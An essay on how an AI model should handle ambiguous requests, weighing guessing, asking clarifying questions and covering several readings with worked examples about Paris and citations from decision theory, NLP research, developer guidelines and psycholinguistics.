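For the evenly matched name, guessing is now better than asking only if users catch about 94% of the wrong answers. If p is 0.8, catching about 63% is enough. When corrections take little effort, the expected loss is roughly the chance that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the user misses the error and by B + L. Halving either chance roughly halves the loss, so the visibility of errors matters as much as their probability.

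A Shakespeare scholar who asks about Anne Hathaway will notice at once if the answer describes the actress. The danger is greater when two economists share a name and a student asks for a summary of one's views, because a summary of the other's may look plausible. Users may also notice a mistake too late to fix it. If a model books a nonrefundable hotel room in the wrong Paris, the user will notice when she gets the confirmation email, but she will still lose the price of the room.

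*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the value of asking and the value of acting before each turn, including what it might learn if the user corrects it. In a test on ambiguous questions, the researchers let simulated users correct wrong answers instead of ending the conversation after the first one. The system then asked fewer questions, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for every other method they compared. But the standard simulated user corrects every answer that doesn't match the intended meaning, which makes v equal to 1. People who ask about things they don't know will miss more wrong answers, so a model that relied as heavily on their corrections would guess too often.

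### Horvitz's three options

The idea of weighing the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it predates language models. By 1961, decision theorists were using it to decide whether an experiment was worth running. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied it to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step.

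Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that read the user's incoming email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz calculated the expected utility of each option at every probability and found two thresholds at which the best option changes. LookOut should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

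The rule for Paris is Horvitz's upper threshold, applied to someone who has already made a request. A question is more useful in that situation because a user who answers "Texas" still gets the population she wanted, whereas LookOut's question bothered the user for nothing if she had no meeting to schedule.

Horvitz stressed that the thresholds should depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, waiting does more harm, so the program should act sooner. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

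He also wanted wrong guesses to be easy to correct. LookOut filled in the appointment but left the user to edit and save it, and when it couldn't work out the day, it showed her the whole week. A model could likewise fill in the hotel booking form and leave the user to submit it. She could then correct a wrong guess about Paris in a few seconds, provided she reads the form.

### Estimating what the user might mean

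To use the rule, a model needs an estimate of p. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that earlier research mostly treated requests as either ambiguous or not, although many ambiguous requests have one dominant reading. In their example, "She's from Boston" typically doesn't mean Boston, Georgia. Zhang and Choi therefore define the task as giving each request a score that predicts how much a clarification would improve the model's answer.

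A model can be unsure what the user means or unsure of the answer, and asking the user helps only with the first. A good score should be high when the request is ambiguous and the model would know the answer once the meaning was clear. The simple rule leaves out the second condition because it is based on the assumption that a model always answers correctly after asking.

Zhang and Choi tested scores meant to pick out the inputs where clarification would help most. The tasks were question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a model could receive clarifications for only 10%, 20% or 30% of the inputs. GPT-3.5 was given all the possible readings and wrote both the clarifying questions and the users' replies. The tests therefore measure how well a method chooses when to ask, but not whether the model can write a good question.

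Their results also show how much a dominant reading reduces the value of asking. When they counted every reading of a question equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they used the readings that the original annotators had answered, which are closer to what people usually mean, it raised accuracy by 10 points, from 51.8% to 61.8%.

Their own scoring method, INTENT-SIM, works by simulating users:

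1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten replies that a user might give.
3. Another model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The score is the *entropy* of the groups, a measure of how spread out the replies are.

The entropy is the sum of −q ln q over all the groups, where q is the share of replies in each group. In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The user means awards won in 80% of the simulated replies and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of about 0.50. A 60–40 split gives 0.67, and ten replies that all mean the same thing give 0.

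INTENT-SIM beat the other methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but mostly by small margins. Zhang and Choi scored each method by how often it ranked an input that clarification would improve above one that it wouldn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63. It did best with GPT-3 on question answering, where clarifying the 30% of questions it ranked highest brought 49% of the improvement from clarifying them all. A simpler method, which measures how much the model's answers vary, did equally well there. The models tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

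Ten simulated replies are too few when the stakes are high. Suppose each has a 0.97 chance of meaning Paris, France. All ten will mean France about 74% of the time, giving an entropy of 0, and a model that relied on this score would book the hotel. Zhang and Choi also use a sampling setting that makes likely words even more likely, so a reply meaning Texas would probably appear even less often. This method can't distinguish 0.97 from 0.99, which the model would need to do to act safely on the hotel request.

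Entropy also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of methods that rely on uncertainty alone, including Zhang and Choi's. The two Paris requests could get the same score, although only the hotel request justifies a question. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that high-stakes settings call for more questions, but in their framework someone has to set the question budget separately. Dong and colleagues instead have the model estimate how much each possible question would improve the outcome, subtract the burden of asking, and ask only if the result is positive.

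### Questions about the obvious

The usual objection to clarifying questions is that they are irritating, and that a model seems obtuse if it replies "Which Paris?" to a question about the Eiffel Tower. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, people react this way because questioning a plain reference suggests that the speaker was unclear or, if she was clear, makes the listener look incompetent. Listeners therefore often let a doubtful reference pass, or even pretend to understand it, and hope that the rest of the conversation will make it clear.

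The objection is right about the population of Paris, where the model already answers under the rule, but it is much weaker for the hotel. Booking at once would be the better choice only if the penalty for asking were above 0.63, over three times the assumed amount. Few people would be that annoyed by a question that might save them the price of a room.

The loss from asking may still be greater than it looks, especially in writing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study in which people explaining how to assemble a pump checked their references less often by keyboard than by telephone. Some written questions also never get a reply. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a study of how people deal with misunderstandings on the site, describes these repairs in its subtitle as "widely initiated but often uncompleted". If one user in 20 gives up when a model asks her something, the average loss from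 a question rises from 0.2 to about 0.25, because she never gets an answer.

The value of asking depends largely on whether the question is worth answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 76 people described pictures to an assistant that asked them questions before generating an image. Participants could stop answering whenever they liked. An assistant trained to ask useful questions produced closer matches than the untrained version, with fewer questions and in less time. However, a description of a picture leaves many details open, so useful questions are much easier to find there than for a request with one obvious reading.

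A model can also ask in a way that doesn't sound obtuse. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of conversation in Vietnamese, lists five common ways in English of querying what someone said, from "huh?" to offering an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Asking "Paris, France?" shows that the model saw the obvious meaning, and the user only has to say yes, whereas "Which Paris?" suggests that the model missed it and makes the user specify the city. For the hotel, the model could confirm the details most travel agents would check anyway by writing, "This is a non-refundable room in Paris, France, for Friday night. Shall I book it?"

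## The case for covering several referents, or answering one and saying so

A clarifying question delays every user, including the 97 in 100 who meant the obvious city, whereas a few extra words in the answer take little time to read. If a user asks for the population of Paris, a model can cover both cities by giving the French figure and adding that Paris, Texas, has about 25,000 people.

A model has three ways of covering more than one candidate:

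- It can list answers for several candidates in one reply.
- It can vary its choice, so that some replies are about France and some about Texas.
- It can give a default with a note, naming the candidate it assumed.

Varying the choice is usually a mistake when each user gets a single answer, though it may sound the fairest because people who mean Texas would sometimes get the answer they want.

### Picking at random

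Suppose 1,000 people ask for the population of Paris, and 970 mean the French capital while 30 mean Paris, Texas. A model that always answers for France will be right 970 times. A model that picks at random, choosing France 97% of the time and Texas 3% of the time, will be right for about 941 of the people who mean France and one of those who mean Texas. That is about 942 right answers, 28 fewer than if it had always chosen France.

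Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it is less accurate when the candidates are closer in likelihood. With odds of 60 to 40, always choosing the likelier candidate is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for matching (0.6² + 0.4²).

If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, matching is right with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. No probability exceeds the largest, so this sum is at most the largest multiplied by (p₁ + p₂ + …). The probabilities add up to 1, so matching can't be right more often than always picking the most probable candidate. The two are equally accurate only when all the candidates are equally probable, and then it makes no difference which one the model picks.

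A language model can end up matching without anyone planning it. These models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so a model that gives the Texan reading a 3% chance may act on it about three times in 100. Developers can reduce this by lowering a setting called *temperature*, which makes likely words even more likely.

Variety does help when the user sees several results together and keeps the one she likes, as with image generators that return four pictures. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users who ask for an archaeologist with a hat and a bullwhip want Indiana Jones, and the other 40 want somebody else. Four pictures of Jones satisfy 60 users. If the model decides at random for each picture, with the same 60–40 odds, about 93 users find at least one picture of the kind they wanted. Two pictures of each kind satisfy all 100, so even here planning the variety works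 better than leaving it to chance, though a user who wanted Jones has two versions to choose from instead of four.

A model should also vary its answer when a user presses "try again", because the user has probably just seen the wrong thing. It should treat the press as evidence against its last answer and move on to the next candidate. If it sampled again at the same odds, with a 3% chance of Texas each time, five more tries would produce Texas at least once only 14% of the time.

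There is also a case for variety when one system serves millions of people. A user who will accept any archaeologist loses nothing if the picture varies. A model that always draws the same rugged man in a fedora gives each of these users an acceptable picture, but the public as a whole gets a million pictures of one man. This argument applies only to users who have nobody in particular in mind, so it doesn't justify telling 29 people the population of the wrong city.

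### When a second answer is worth reading

We can work out when to list another candidate the same way we worked out when to ask. As before, B is the benefit of a right answer, L is the harm of a wrong one, and c is the burden of a question. Let q be the probability that the user means that candidate, and d the effort of reading an answer about it.

If the model leaves that candidate out, a user who meant it suffers L and misses B. If the model includes it, she gets B. Including it therefore gains q(B + L) on average, while every user pays d. So the model should start with the most probable candidate and keep adding the next one as long as:

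q(B + L) > d

For the population of Paris, q is 0.03 and B + L is 2, so a short note about Texas gains 0.06. Suppose that reading the note subtracts 0.03, about a seventh of the 0.2 that a question subtracts. The note is then worth including, even though the question wasn't worth asking. At these values, any candidate with a probability above 1.5% is worth mentioning, which excludes Paris, Ontario, at perhaps half a per cent.

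The table shows the average value of each policy to the user, where a right answer is worth 1.

| Request | Answer for one candidate | Ask | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of Paris | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| A name with two about equally famous bearers | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Non-refundable hotel in Paris | 0.37 | 0.80 | about −19 |

Asking beat guessing earlier for the evenly matched name, but the middle row shows that answering for both people beats asking, as long as the answers are short. If the user wants an essay on the economist rather than his date of birth, having to read or skip a second essay might carry a penalty of 0.5, and then asking is better again. For the hotel, covering both places would mean booking a room that nobody will use.

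The stopping rule can make a list too long when there are many candidates. Suppose a user asks about John Smith, and 40 John Smiths are equally likely. Each has a probability of 0.025, so including him adds 0.05 in expected value and subtracts 0.03 for the extra reading, and the rule includes all 40. Reading the other 39 entries then subtracts 1.17, which is more than the right answer is worth. The rule only compares including each entry with leaving it out, but a model also has to compare the whole list with asking a question. At these values, a complete list is better than a question only if it has no more than six extra entries.

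People may lose patience with lists much sooner than that. *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics* (Williams and Scheutz, 2016) cites an experiment by Marge and Rudnicky on robots that receive an ambiguous command. People preferred a robot that listed the options to one that asked them to confirm a single option, even when confirming would have been more efficient.

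In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz tested how many options a robot should list when it asks what someone meant. They had 30 people imagine telling a robot to pick up "the mug" from a table with several mugs of different colours. The robot could name every mug in its question or just ask "Which mug would you like?" With two mugs, 70% wanted it to name both. Only 20% wanted the full list with three mugs, and only 10% with six. The researchers recommend that robots list the options only when there are two.

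These were options inside a question, which is not quite the same as a list of answers. A reader can skim a written list of populations, whereas someone listening to a robot has to hear all six mugs described. The mugs were also equally likely, so the preference against confirming doesn't necessarily count against asking "Paris, France?" before booking a hotel. A robot that picks one of two mugs and asks whether it's the right one will be wrong half the time, but a model that asks about Paris, France, will hear "yes" 97 times in 100.

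### Naming the assumption

The shortest way to allow for a second candidate is to name the one the answer is about. "Paris, France, has about two million inhabitants" adds only the word "France". It doesn't give the population of Paris, Texas, but a user who meant that city has a chance to notice the mistake.

Suppose that half of the users who mean Texas would spot the mistake from the number alone, that naming France raises this to nine in ten, and that correcting the model costs 0.4, as in the earlier calculation. Three replies then compare as follows:

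- The bare number leads to an average loss of 0.036.
- Naming France cuts that loss to 0.017. If the extra word costs 0.005 to read, the total is 0.022.
- Giving both populations prevents the loss but costs 0.03 to read.

Naming the assumption is therefore the better choice, and once the model has done so, including the second population is no longer worth the space. For the evenly matched name, giving both answers is better. Naming the assumption still leaves a total of about 0.23, because 40 users in 100 have to correct the model or go away misinformed, while the total for giving both answers is 0.03.

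This suggests that when one referent is dominant, a model should answer about that one and note the assumption, and otherwise it should list the candidates. The numbers behind this are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A note that only names the assumption leaves work for everyone who meant something else, so it suits requests where there are few such people.

### Wikipedia, search results and question sets

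Wikipedia has long handled ambiguous terms in much this way. Under its disambiguation guideline, a term with a primary topic leads straight to that topic's article, so a reader who types "Paris" gets the article about the French capital. A line at the top states the article's subject and links to a page of other uses. A reader who types "Mercury" gets a list instead, because they could easily mean the planet, the metal or the god.

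The line above the Paris article barely slows readers who want the French capital, and it lets the others reach the article they want in two clicks. Most chatbots couldn't write as good a note in the same space, because the link replaces a second answer. But a chatbot has the advantage that a user can simply reply "the one in Texas".

Search engines also receive ambiguous requests, such as "jaguar", which may mean the animal or the car, and they have a page of about ten results to fill. *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) proposes choosing the set of results that maximises the chance that an average user finds at least one useful result. The method adds results one at a time, each time choosing the one most likely to help users who found nothing useful in the earlier results.

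Suppose this method is applied to searches for "Paris", where 97% of searchers mean the city in France and 3% mean the one in Texas, and that each page about the right city has an even chance of satisfying them. The first page about the French city leaves half of the people looking for it unsatisfied, the second leaves a quarter, and so on. A page about the Texan city becomes the better choice only after six about the French one, when fewer than 2% of all searchers are still looking for something about France, so the method ranks it seventh rather than second.

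When a user asks for the population of Paris, one sentence fully answers everyone who meant the French city, so if there is room for more, the next sentence should cover Paris, Texas. For an open-ended request, such as what to see in Paris, more about the French city is probably more useful than anything about the Texan one. This kind of *diversification* therefore helps most when a single answer is all each user needs.

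Researchers later built question-answering datasets that reward systems for covering every reading. Min, Michael and colleagues released *AmbigQA* in 2020, with 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, and found that more than half were ambiguous. A system has to give every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. Many of the ambiguities are easy to miss. *The Simpsons*, for instance, first aired in 1987 as short cartoons within another programme and in 1989 as its own series, so the question of when it first aired has two good answers.

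*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) took 6,316 ambiguous questions and asked for a single paragraph on each that covers the different readings and explains how they differ. Part of the score depends on whether a second model can answer each specific version of the question from the paragraph, so a paragraph does well only if readers can find the answer to whichever version they meant.

Both datasets showed that systems could aim at more than one answer. But they treat a reading that almost nobody has in mind much the same as one that nearly everybody does. A model trained only on scores like these would probably mention Paris, Ontario, to everyone who asks about Paris. Long lists, like the clarifications Zhang and Choi tested, are probably much less useful when most people mean the same thing.

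### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two developers that have published the most about how they want their models to behave both endorse a mixture of guessing, asking and covering several referents. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to state their assumptions, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI (2025) also lists misunderstanding the task among the main risks, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. To avoid this, the model should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

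The first of those phrases is a good test, and it separates the hotel in Paris from the population of Paris.

A *guideline* in the Model Spec is the weakest kind of instruction, and a user can override it implicitly. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who pastes in a column of French cities and asks for their populations has shown that she doesn't want a note about Texas next to Paris. Under the 2025 edition, a model that can't tell whether the user has changed the subject should also assume that the earlier conversation is still relevant, if that is plausible. So after ten messages about Lamar County, the model should take "Paris" to mean the city in Texas.

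OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that models working as agents should fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", which includes avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises. If a user asks for a hotel room in Paris, the model might book one that she can cancel and tell her where it is, so that she has time to correct a wrong guess.

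OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company removed most of the detailed guidance on style, added a subsection called "consider context carefully" and expanded the guidance on communicating side effects. The substance of the old guideline seems to have survived. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar overall. He summarised the new one as having the model "cover all its bases if possible" when a question is ambiguous, and seek clarification as needed.

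If that paraphrase is close to the text, the emphasis has moved slightly from stating an assumption towards covering the alternatives. Literally covering every possibility would mean including unlikely ones such as Paris, Ontario. But covering alternatives fits the broader aim in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive".

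The new edition also has a passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI had more serious cases in mind, such as whether a user will regret sending an angry email, but a model that silently assumes which city a user means is also deciding privately. Naming the city in the answer lets the user see that assumption.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should try to identify "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want" and "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". Principals are the people and companies whose instructions Claude acts on. Much depends on the word "genuine", which the constitution doesn't define. Presumably a name with two equally famous referents qualifies and the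 population of Paris doesn't. The hotel request is harder to classify, because it is no more ambiguous than the one about population.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and point out that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. In another of their examples, an operator (a company that builds a product on Claude) has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted English regardless of the user's language, or may have cared only about formality and not thought of French speakers. If the rest of the instructions don't make clear which, Claude might cover both readings by replying formally in English and French.

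That example adds a reason, missing from the arithmetic, to cover several referents. Claude can't ask the operator what they meant, because the operator usually isn't following the conversation. The same problem arises when a user sets a task and goes to bed, or when a model writes a report that other people will read. Asking is impossible or very slow in these cases, so the model has to choose between guessing silently, guessing and saying so, and writing a reply that works under both readings.

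Neither developer gives a number for how probable a reading must be before a model acts on it. Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer judgement to strict rules. They do warn against adding excessive caveats or asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks".

### Clutter, hedging and notes that nobody reads

The most common complaint is also about caveats. Almost every name is shared, and a model that noted every possible referent would be tedious. An answer about Einstein's time in Princeton doesn't need to specify which Einstein or which Princeton.

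The stopping rule excludes these notes because context makes the alternatives so unlikely. When a pupil asks how tall the Eiffel Tower in Paris is, the chance that she means the small replica in Paris, Texas, is perhaps one in 1,000, so a note's expected benefit is 0.002, against a d of 0.03. However, d rises as notes are added. One note is easy to read, but a user given five may skip them all, including the one she needed. A model should therefore count the attention that each note takes away from the others, which argues for a threshold above 1.5% in a long answer.

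Some replies have no room for a note. OpenAI mentions developers whose software uses the model's output directly and typically needs it in a precise format. A program that expects a number may crash if it receives a sentence about Texas, so the note has to go somewhere else, such as a separate field or a log.

A reply that gives the populations of both Paris, France and Paris, Texas makes two definite claims, and either could be false. Another complaint, that listing several answers is a way of never being wrong, would be fair if the model wrote that Paris has "somewhere between 25,000 and two million inhabitants, depending on what you mean". When each city has its own figure, the user knows which one she needs because she knows which city she meant. But if the model lists two figures for the same city because it can't remember whether the population is two million or three, the user has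 to choose between them while knowing even less than the model does.

The charge of hedging is stronger when the user doesn't know which candidate she needs. A student told to read "Smith on trade" may not know which Smith her teacher meant. If the model summarizes two of them, she still has to work out which is the right one. A model trained on economics should tell her that it is almost certainly Adam Smith, and explain why.

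A note helps only if the user reads it. If only half of the people who mean Paris, Texas, notice the second population, the gain from including it falls from 0.06 to 0.03, which merely offsets the loss. The note's position probably matters a good deal. The pupil in Norway who is writing about small American towns is unlikely to copy down "Paris, France, has about two million inhabitants" without noticing the country. She could easily miss a list of assumptions at the end of a long report, and by then the wrong city might have shaped every page. In a long task, the model does better to state its assumption at the start, when it is still easy to change.

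An announcement is a weak safeguard for irreversible actions, even if most people read it. Suppose the model writes that it will book the non-refundable room in Paris, France, in an hour unless the user objects. If a share r of the users who mean Texas read this in time, the expected loss is 0.63 × (1 − r), compared with 0.2 for asking. The announcement is better only if more than about 68% of those users read it within the hour. An unread question also does less harm than an unread announcement, because it leaves the user without a room for now instead of with a paid room in the wrong country.

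## How people resolve references to the famous

According to the coordination argument, listeners take an unclear reference to mean whatever stands out because they expect the speaker to have counted on them to do so. Experiments support the claim that listeners choose what stands out, although people also ask for clarification more often than the argument implies. It is much less certain that they choose it because of what they expect of the speaker.

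### "This flower" and "this man"

In 1970 the psychologist David Olson proposed that speakers refer to a thing by finding words that fit it and none of the alternatives. If reference always worked this way, nobody could answer a question about "this flower" while looking at a picture of several. In *Common Ground and the Understanding of Demonstrative Reference*, Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) tested whether people can answer such questions, and Clark and Bangerter summarise the results.

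A student approached people on the Stanford campus, handed each of them a photograph of a garden with four types of flower, and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" One flower stood out in only some of the photographs. In another experiment, the photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then US president, beside David Stockman, his budget director. The two men were equally prominent. The student asked either a confident question, "You know who this man is, don't you?", or a doubtful one, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?"

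| Situation | Answered at once | Asked which one |
|---|---|---|
| One flower stood out | 55% | 45% |
| No flower stood out | 15% | 85% |
| Confident question about "this man" | 80%, all "Reagan" | 20% |
| Doubtful question about "this man" | 20%, all "Stockman" | 80% |

Everyone could name both men afterwards, so the people who said "Reagan" hadn't failed to recognise Stockman. They all rated Reagan as more familiar than Stockman to Stanford students.

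Reagan's fame made him the obvious answer to the confident question but ruled him out as an answer to the doubtful one, because nobody would doubt that a Stanford student could recognise the president. A user might express similar doubt to a model by writing, "You may not have heard of it, but what is the population of Paris?" She almost certainly doesn't mean the French capital, but a model that goes by fame alone will choose it.

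The doubtful question left most people unsure rather than convinced that Sam meant Stockman. That makes sense if the wording favored Stockman about as strongly as fame favored Reagan. Suppose a listener would give Reagan a probability of 0.9 before hearing the question, and that people are nine times as likely to use the doubtful wording about someone like Stockman. The two men are then equally likely, and the listener should ask which one Sam meant. For Stockman's probability to reach 0.85, people would have to be about 50 times as likely to use that wording about someone like him.

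It is harder to explain why 20% of people asked which man Sam meant by the confident question, and why 45% asked about the flower that stood out. One reason may be that asking was easy, since Sam was standing there and "This one?" takes a second to say and a second to answer. The listener could also see both men in the photograph, whereas someone reading the word "Paris" doesn't see a town in Texas. People would probably ask about a famous name less often than they asked Sam which man he meant. Accounts also differ on how much the flower stood out. Clark and Bangerter call it "a bit more salient" than the others, while *Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) calls it much more salient. If it stood out only slightly, it is not surprising that 45% asked.

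The percentages are rough. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, described the Reagan experiment before its full publication and reported that two of the 20 people who heard the doubtful question thought Sam meant Reagan. In Clark and Bangerter's later account, nobody did. The 20% who said "Stockman" would be four people, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. In both accounts, the wording turned people away from Reagan.

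### Salient to whom?

Clark and Murphy explain such results by what they call the *design assumption*. Listeners assume that the speaker chose words with them in mind and had good reason to think they could work out the referent from common ground. Suppose Anne points towards two men, one dressed as Napoleon, and tells Pierre to look at "that man". Pierre reasons that she must expect him to know which one she means, so the man must be distinctive in some way, and he looks at the one dressed as Napoleon.

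Keysar objects that Pierre might look at Napoleon just because Napoleon caught his eye. Keysar once asked a florist "How much is that flower?" while waving at a display, and she at once quoted the price of a stunning Bird of Paradise. She may have reasoned that it stood out to both of them, but anything that stands out to both people also stands out to the listener. Her answer therefore also fits a simpler theory, in which she chose the flower that stood out to her without considering what he could see.

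He compares the problem to that of a young academic who asks a saint to bless his papers before he submits them. The saint blesses only good papers, and journals accept every one she blesses. The academic comes to believe the blessings work, but the papers might have been accepted because they were good. To find out, the academic would have to submit some good papers without a blessing.

Keysar accepts that eyesight alone can't explain the Reagan experiment, because the photograph was the same for both questions. But listeners may have matched "You know who this man is" to the man they knew better, without thinking about what Sam could expect them to know. In a separate survey that Clark and Murphy mention, people said they assumed that everyone knew Reagan and that not everyone knew Stockman. The survey shows that people have beliefs about what others know, but not that listeners used those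 beliefs to answer Sam.

The two explanations lead to different behaviour when something stands out to the listener but not to the speaker. Suppose a stranger in a New York airport asks a resident of Lamar County, Texas, how long it takes to fly to Paris. The resident may think of Paris, Texas, if she goes by what stands out to her, but she will think of Paris, France, if she goes by what she and the stranger can both be expected to know. Keysar's proposed test similarly keeps the listener's knowledge fixed and varies only whether the speaker shares it.

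In *Disambiguation by Community Membership* (Gerrig and Littman, 1990), students at Yale imagined hearing someone say "That game was a disaster" after a football match between Yale and Brown. They were more confident about what the speaker meant when she was a friend than when she was a stranger, and her community still made a difference when they had to answer quickly. In another experiment, judgements based only on the speaker's community matched judgements based on certain knowledge, unless someone challenged them. People therefore seem willing to treat "she is one of us" as good evidence of what a speaker means. However, the students had to work out which result the speaker considered a disaster, not which game she meant, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people interpret names.

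In *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices* (Isaacs and Clark, 1987), people described pictures of New York landmarks to a partner who either knew the city or didn't. They worked out almost immediately how much the partner knew, and chose between names and descriptions accordingly. As *What's in a Name?* (2016) points out, a name works only if the listener knows the thing by that name. A visitor may recognise a photograph of the Rockefeller Center without knowing its name.

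An older field experiment had much the same result. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, describe how a researcher called Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston for directions to Jordan-Marsh, a local department store. He asked some in a Boston accent, some in his native rural Missouri accent, and others in a Boston accent while saying he was from out of town. People gave longer and more detailed directions when he said he was from out of town or sounded like it. The pedestrians' knowledge of Boston was the same in all three conditions, so the experiment meets Keysar's standard.

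These results support the step of the coordination argument in which speakers add words for listeners who might otherwise misunderstand. But speakers don't always do this. Kutlak and colleagues report sceptics' view that people can consider what others know but may not do so very often. In one experiment, Wu and Keysar taught people invented names for strange shapes, such as "Abypit", and found that they often used these names with partners who couldn't have known them. But when Heller and colleagues re-examined the experiment, they found that speakers tended to use an unfamiliar name when the partner had enough other information to identify the shape. The speakers may therefore have been teaching the name rather than forgetting that the partner didn't know it.

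Nobody has settled that dispute. In a more recent summary, *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations* (2025) says that common ground makes comprehension faster and more accurate, but that people occasionally draw on knowledge only they have. The right probability for the bare name "Paris" is therefore somewhere between 0.90, calculated without considering the speaker's reasoning, and 0.97, calculated by assuming that every speaker thinks about the listener.

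### Do listeners reason as the RSA model predicts?

The RSA model is more precise because it predicts how far a listener should shift towards one candidate after considering what else the speaker could have said. Frank and Goodman tested it by showing people sets of three objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. Another bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue".

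Frank and Goodman used a third group to measure the prior. They told this group that a speaker had used a word they didn't know to refer to one of the objects, and asked them to bet on which one. Because the word didn't help them, they could bet only on what seemed most worth talking about. We could measure the prior for Paris in a similar way, by telling people that someone had asked for the population of one of the two cities but noise had drowned out the name.

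People's bets on objects after an unknown word correlated only weakly (0.19) with bets after a known word. When Frank and Goodman combined the unknown-word bets with their model of the speaker, the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the known-word bets. Part of that fit came from easy cases, where the word fitted only one object or ruled one out. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation was 0.87.

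That is still a strong result, but in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) argue that it has little to do with reasoning about speakers. In about a third of Frank and Goodman's cases, the word fitted only one object, and in another 40%, reasoning could not have resolved the ambiguity. Listeners could gain from thinking about the speaker in only about a quarter of the cases. Frank and Goodman also hadn't compared their model with a simpler one.

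Sikos and colleagues supplied a baseline, a literal listener who rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit and then bets on the rest according to the prior. That first step also explains why the bets people made after hearing an unknown word had seemed unimportant. People spread those bets over all three objects, including ones that a word such as "blue" would exclude. The bets can't match those of listeners who heard "blue" until someone removes the excluded objects.

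In an experiment with 3,374 people who each made one choice, the literal listener model predicted the choices slightly better than RSA did. Its predictions correlated with the choices at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for RSA. Without the cases where the answer was certain, the correlations were 0.61 for the literal listener and 0.52 for RSA.

The most informative cases are those where another word the speaker could have used fits only one object. Suppose the picture shows a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, and the speaker says "blue". If she had meant the mitt, she could have said "mitt", which fits nothing else, so she probably means the boot. RSA predicts a fairly modest preference for the boot. Under Frank and Goodman's formula, a speaker who means the blue boot says "blue" half the time, and one who means the mitt says it a third of the time. If the objects are equally salient, the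 listener should choose the boot 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a literal listener.

The next table shows both models applied to the average salience ratings from two of Sikos and colleagues' experiments and from an earlier replication they discuss. Each figure is the share of listeners who choose the object favoured by reasoning about the speaker, such as the blue boot.

| Experiment | Word heard | Literal listener with prior | RSA | People |
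|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier replication | Colour | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| Earlier replication | Shape | 17% | 24% | 35% |
| Experiment 1 | Colour | 51% | 61% | 49% |
| Experiment 1 | Shape | 58% | 67% | 46% |
| Experiment 2 | Colour | 54% | 64% | 64% |
| Experiment 2 | Shape | 50% | 60% | 45% |

The results are mixed. In experiment 1, people who heard "blue" or "boot" more or less guessed between the two objects that fitted. In experiment 2, people who heard a colour word behaved just as RSA predicts, but people who heard a shape word didn't. Sikos and colleagues attribute the shape-word result in the earlier replication to salience, because 65% of people chose the object that stood out. That seems hasty, since salience alone predicts that 83% would choose it. Something moved people towards the less salient object, and reasoning about the speaker is an obvious possibility.

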